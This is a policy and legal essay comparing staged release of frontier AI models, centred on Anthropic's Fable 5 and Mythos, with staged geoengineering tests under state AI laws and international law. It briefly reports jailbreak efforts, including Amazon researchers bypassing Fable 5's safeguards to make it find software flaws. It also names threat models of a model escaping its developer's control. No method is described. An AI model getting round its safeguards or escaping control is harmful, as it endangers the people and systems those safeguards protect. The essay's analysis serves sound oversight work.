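Some AI companies now release their most capable systems in stages, much as a careful research team would release particles. Each stage reaches a wider group of users, with checks before the next. The company itself judges whether the next stage is safe, and people in other countries may bear part of the risk if it is wrong.

### From about fifty organisations to the public

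On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes this to the large increase in the model's capabilities. The main concern was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, a skill that would help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing flaws first.

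Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before a wider release, and Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, quotes its plan to try them first on a less risky model. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

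Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on the same day, but released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Separate AI programs check users' requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outsiders had tried for more than 1,000 hours, in return for rewards, without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

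Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

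The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. The company added a safeguard against the technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Officials had also asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

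The company's home government could therefore stop a release far faster than an international court could have. But it acted to protect American security, not to meet a duty to other countries. The British institute's tests before the release were the closest thing to consultation abroad, and they were voluntary.

### What triggers a duty under the AI laws

Under customary international law, duties apply when an activity poses a risk of significant harm. The main AI laws start instead from the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which the company can count.

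Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that level if it considers the model just as risky. These duties have applied since August 2025.

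Three American states use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any developer above the threshold to publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and the law's fines apply only to them.

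New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled largely on the other two laws. The table's reporting periods for Illinois come from the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

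| Law | Computing threshold | Who receives incident reports | Time allowed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 for these duties |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
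| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027; yearly audits from 2028 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three American laws shorten the period to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The computing threshold determines who has duties, but the assessments are about harm. California requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

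California's threshold is far higher than significant harm, which need only be more than detectable. If a model attacked a foreign hospital's computers and 30 patients died, the harm would clearly be significant, but it would not meet California's definition. But a Californian developer must publish its report even if it concludes that its model is safe, whereas a state that honestly concludes that an outdoor test is safe owes no assessment or notice.

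None of the four laws requires notice to another country. Notice to the European Commission comes closest, because the Commission acts for 27 countries, but it has no duty to pass the notice to a government outside the EU. California's officials may send incident reports to the federal government and to other bodies within the state, but no foreign government is on the list. New York's regulator may send them to "other governmental entities", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That phrase might include foreign governments, but the regulator doesn't have to send the reports to anyone.

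Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can choose to give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains.

### Whether the duty of prevention covers AI

Customary law could fill the gap, but no international court has yet applied the duty of prevention to harm from AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because the technology might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which states have mostly used for the environment, and on the right to life in human rights law. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law that has expanded to cover any existential threat, even if scientists disagree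 about its probability.

The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion gives this argument some support because it made precaution part of due diligence. But the Court was writing about the environment, and Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content. Their argument is also mainly about extinction, so it offers much less guidance on a model that might help criminals rob a foreign bank. Even if the argument establishes a duty to regulate, that duty would not by itself require notification.

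The opposing view is that states accepted these rules for environmental damage and have not agreed to extend them. The Court describes the duty as one to prevent significant harm to the *environment* of other states, and Sulyok notes that the case law concerns harm to things like habitats, biodiversity and water. A similar argument has arisen over cyberattacks. In a speech in December 2020, Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, said that nobody should automatically presume that a customary rule from the physical world applies in cyberspace. He was not speaking about AI models, but his reasoning would apply to them too. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for unlawful acts online, but it presented this as a voluntary norm.

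There is a good argument that the duty of prevention extends beyond environmental harm, though it is an inference and no court has adopted it. The duty comes from an older rule that states must not knowingly let their territory be used to violate other states' rights. The leading case on that rule, *Corfu Channel*, concerned naval mines. A government that knew a model running in its data centres was attacking foreign hospitals could hardly claim that it owed those countries nothing.

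But that rule concerns what a state *knows*. It is a much weaker basis for requiring a government to screen a model before anyone has used it, and weaker still for requiring notice to other countries. In 2010 the Court relied on a practice of environmental assessment that states had built up over decades, and there is no comparable practice for AI. The general duty of care therefore probably covers some harm from AI, but the sequence of screening, assessment, notification and consultation does not yet apply.

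The International Law Commission's 2001 articles would also be hard to apply because they cover only physical consequences. A cyberattack that opened a dam would qualify, but the theft of bank records probably would not. A model that escaped its developer's control would resemble an explosion in the Commission's example of stockpiled weapons. A criminal's misuse of the model is harder to classify because it depends on somebody's later choice, as using the weapons would, but the Commission meant to exclude policy decisions by governments, not crimes.

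### Problems the two fields share

Experience with outdoor tests may help people who write or follow AI rules, even where the duties do not apply. The parallels here are inferences from the two sets of rules, though California's legislature has recognised the first problem.

A size limit is easy to apply but may miss the risk. In SB 53, the legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and it told a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a computing threshold treats them alike, yet Anthropic thought one safe for the public and the other safe only for vetted users. A limit on radiative forcing has the same weakness because it doesn't measure toxicity. The EU combines a numerical threshold with a power to designate smaller models,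 which seems the better design for both fields.

The party that wants to proceed also does the screening. In California, a large developer sets its own risk thresholds, tests the model against them and publishes a summary. It must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. However, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether the model is safe to release. In the Senate's version, the company chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment may not depend on the result.

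Small steps can add up, as when a company splits a programme of particle releases into smaller ones. SB 53 handles this well for training, because its count of operations includes all later fine-tuning. It handles access less well. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but the wording does not clearly require another when it offers an unchanged model to a million more people. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only single incidents. Ten thousand separate frauds in twenty countries, each costing $200,000, would cause $2 billion in losses without meeting that definition. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, expects states to consider cumulative effects.

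In both fields, the most informative trial may also be the risky one. The first users of Mythos Preview were organisations with strong reasons to behave well, so their experience revealed little about how safeguards would hold up against determined criminals. Paid testers can imitate criminals, but only a public release exposes a model to everyone who might misuse it. The problem is milder for AI than for solar geoengineering, because developers can test a model's hacking skills on an isolated network, while researchers cannot reproduce a monsoon in a laboratory.

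Finally, if notice depends on self-assessment, it may come too late or never come. SB 53 avoids the second problem because a developer must publish its report whatever the report concludes. But the developer may publish on the day of release, which is too late for a foreign government to influence the release. Posting a report on a website is also closer to entering it in a public register than to notifying a government. With little extra effort, a developer could improve on this by giving a few foreign security institutes the same early access that it gives its own government.

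### Where the comparison breaks down

The differences matter at least as much. They too are mostly inferences, drawn from how AI models work and from the Fable 5 case.

An AI model's effects do not scale with the amount released. An official can estimate the forcing from the tonnes of sulphur dioxide released, but there is no equivalent calculation for AI. One skilled attacker with a single copy might do more damage than a hundred million people asking for recipes. Having more users does raise the chance that one of them is dangerous, which is a reason to widen access slowly, but a small first stage can still cause harm. Releasing only a kilogram of chalk limits the harm it can do, but any limit on the harm from an AI model has to come from what the model can do, who is using it and how good the safeguards are.

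Whether a company can undo a release depends on how it releases the model. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers that it or its partners control, so it could shut off access on the day the order arrived. Nobody can remove particles from the stratosphere on demand. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. Users can then strip out many of the safeguards. The company cannot recall those copies, whereas sulphur falls out of the stratosphere within a year or two. Publishing weights is therefore closer to full deployment than to the next small stage, and a developer should assess it that way. SB 53 does not distinguish between publishing weights and providing access, since it defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

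Nobody can predict which countries an AI system will harm, either. A government planning an outdoor test can map the plume and notify the countries under it, but a person in one country can use a model hosted in a second to attack a hospital in any other. It is also unclear whether the state of origin is the one where the company is based, the one with the data centre or the one where the user is. The International Law Commission's preference for territory suggests the one with the data centre, but a company can run one service from data centres in several countries.

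For that reason, it makes more sense to notify all countries, or an international body, than to write to particular neighbours. A warning that a model can break into a certain kind of software might help other countries repair it, but it would also help attackers find the weakness, a danger with no parallel in disclosing that a balloon carries 2 kg of chalk. Anthropic therefore told the makers of the software first. All eleven launch partners are American, so foreign governments had to rely on those companies to protect software that their own hospitals and banks use.

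The last difference is that an AI system may affect other countries before any release. Particles in a sealed tank harm nobody outside the building, but a model that its developer uses only internally might get out of control, or a foreign intelligence service might steal it. A duty that begins with the first public release would miss both dangers. California's legislature defined catastrophic risk to cover a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

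Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, for understandable security reasons, so other countries are unlikely to see them. The incident rules also leave a gap, because unauthorised copying of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered such a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it on that ground, even though a warning to other countries would be most useful then.
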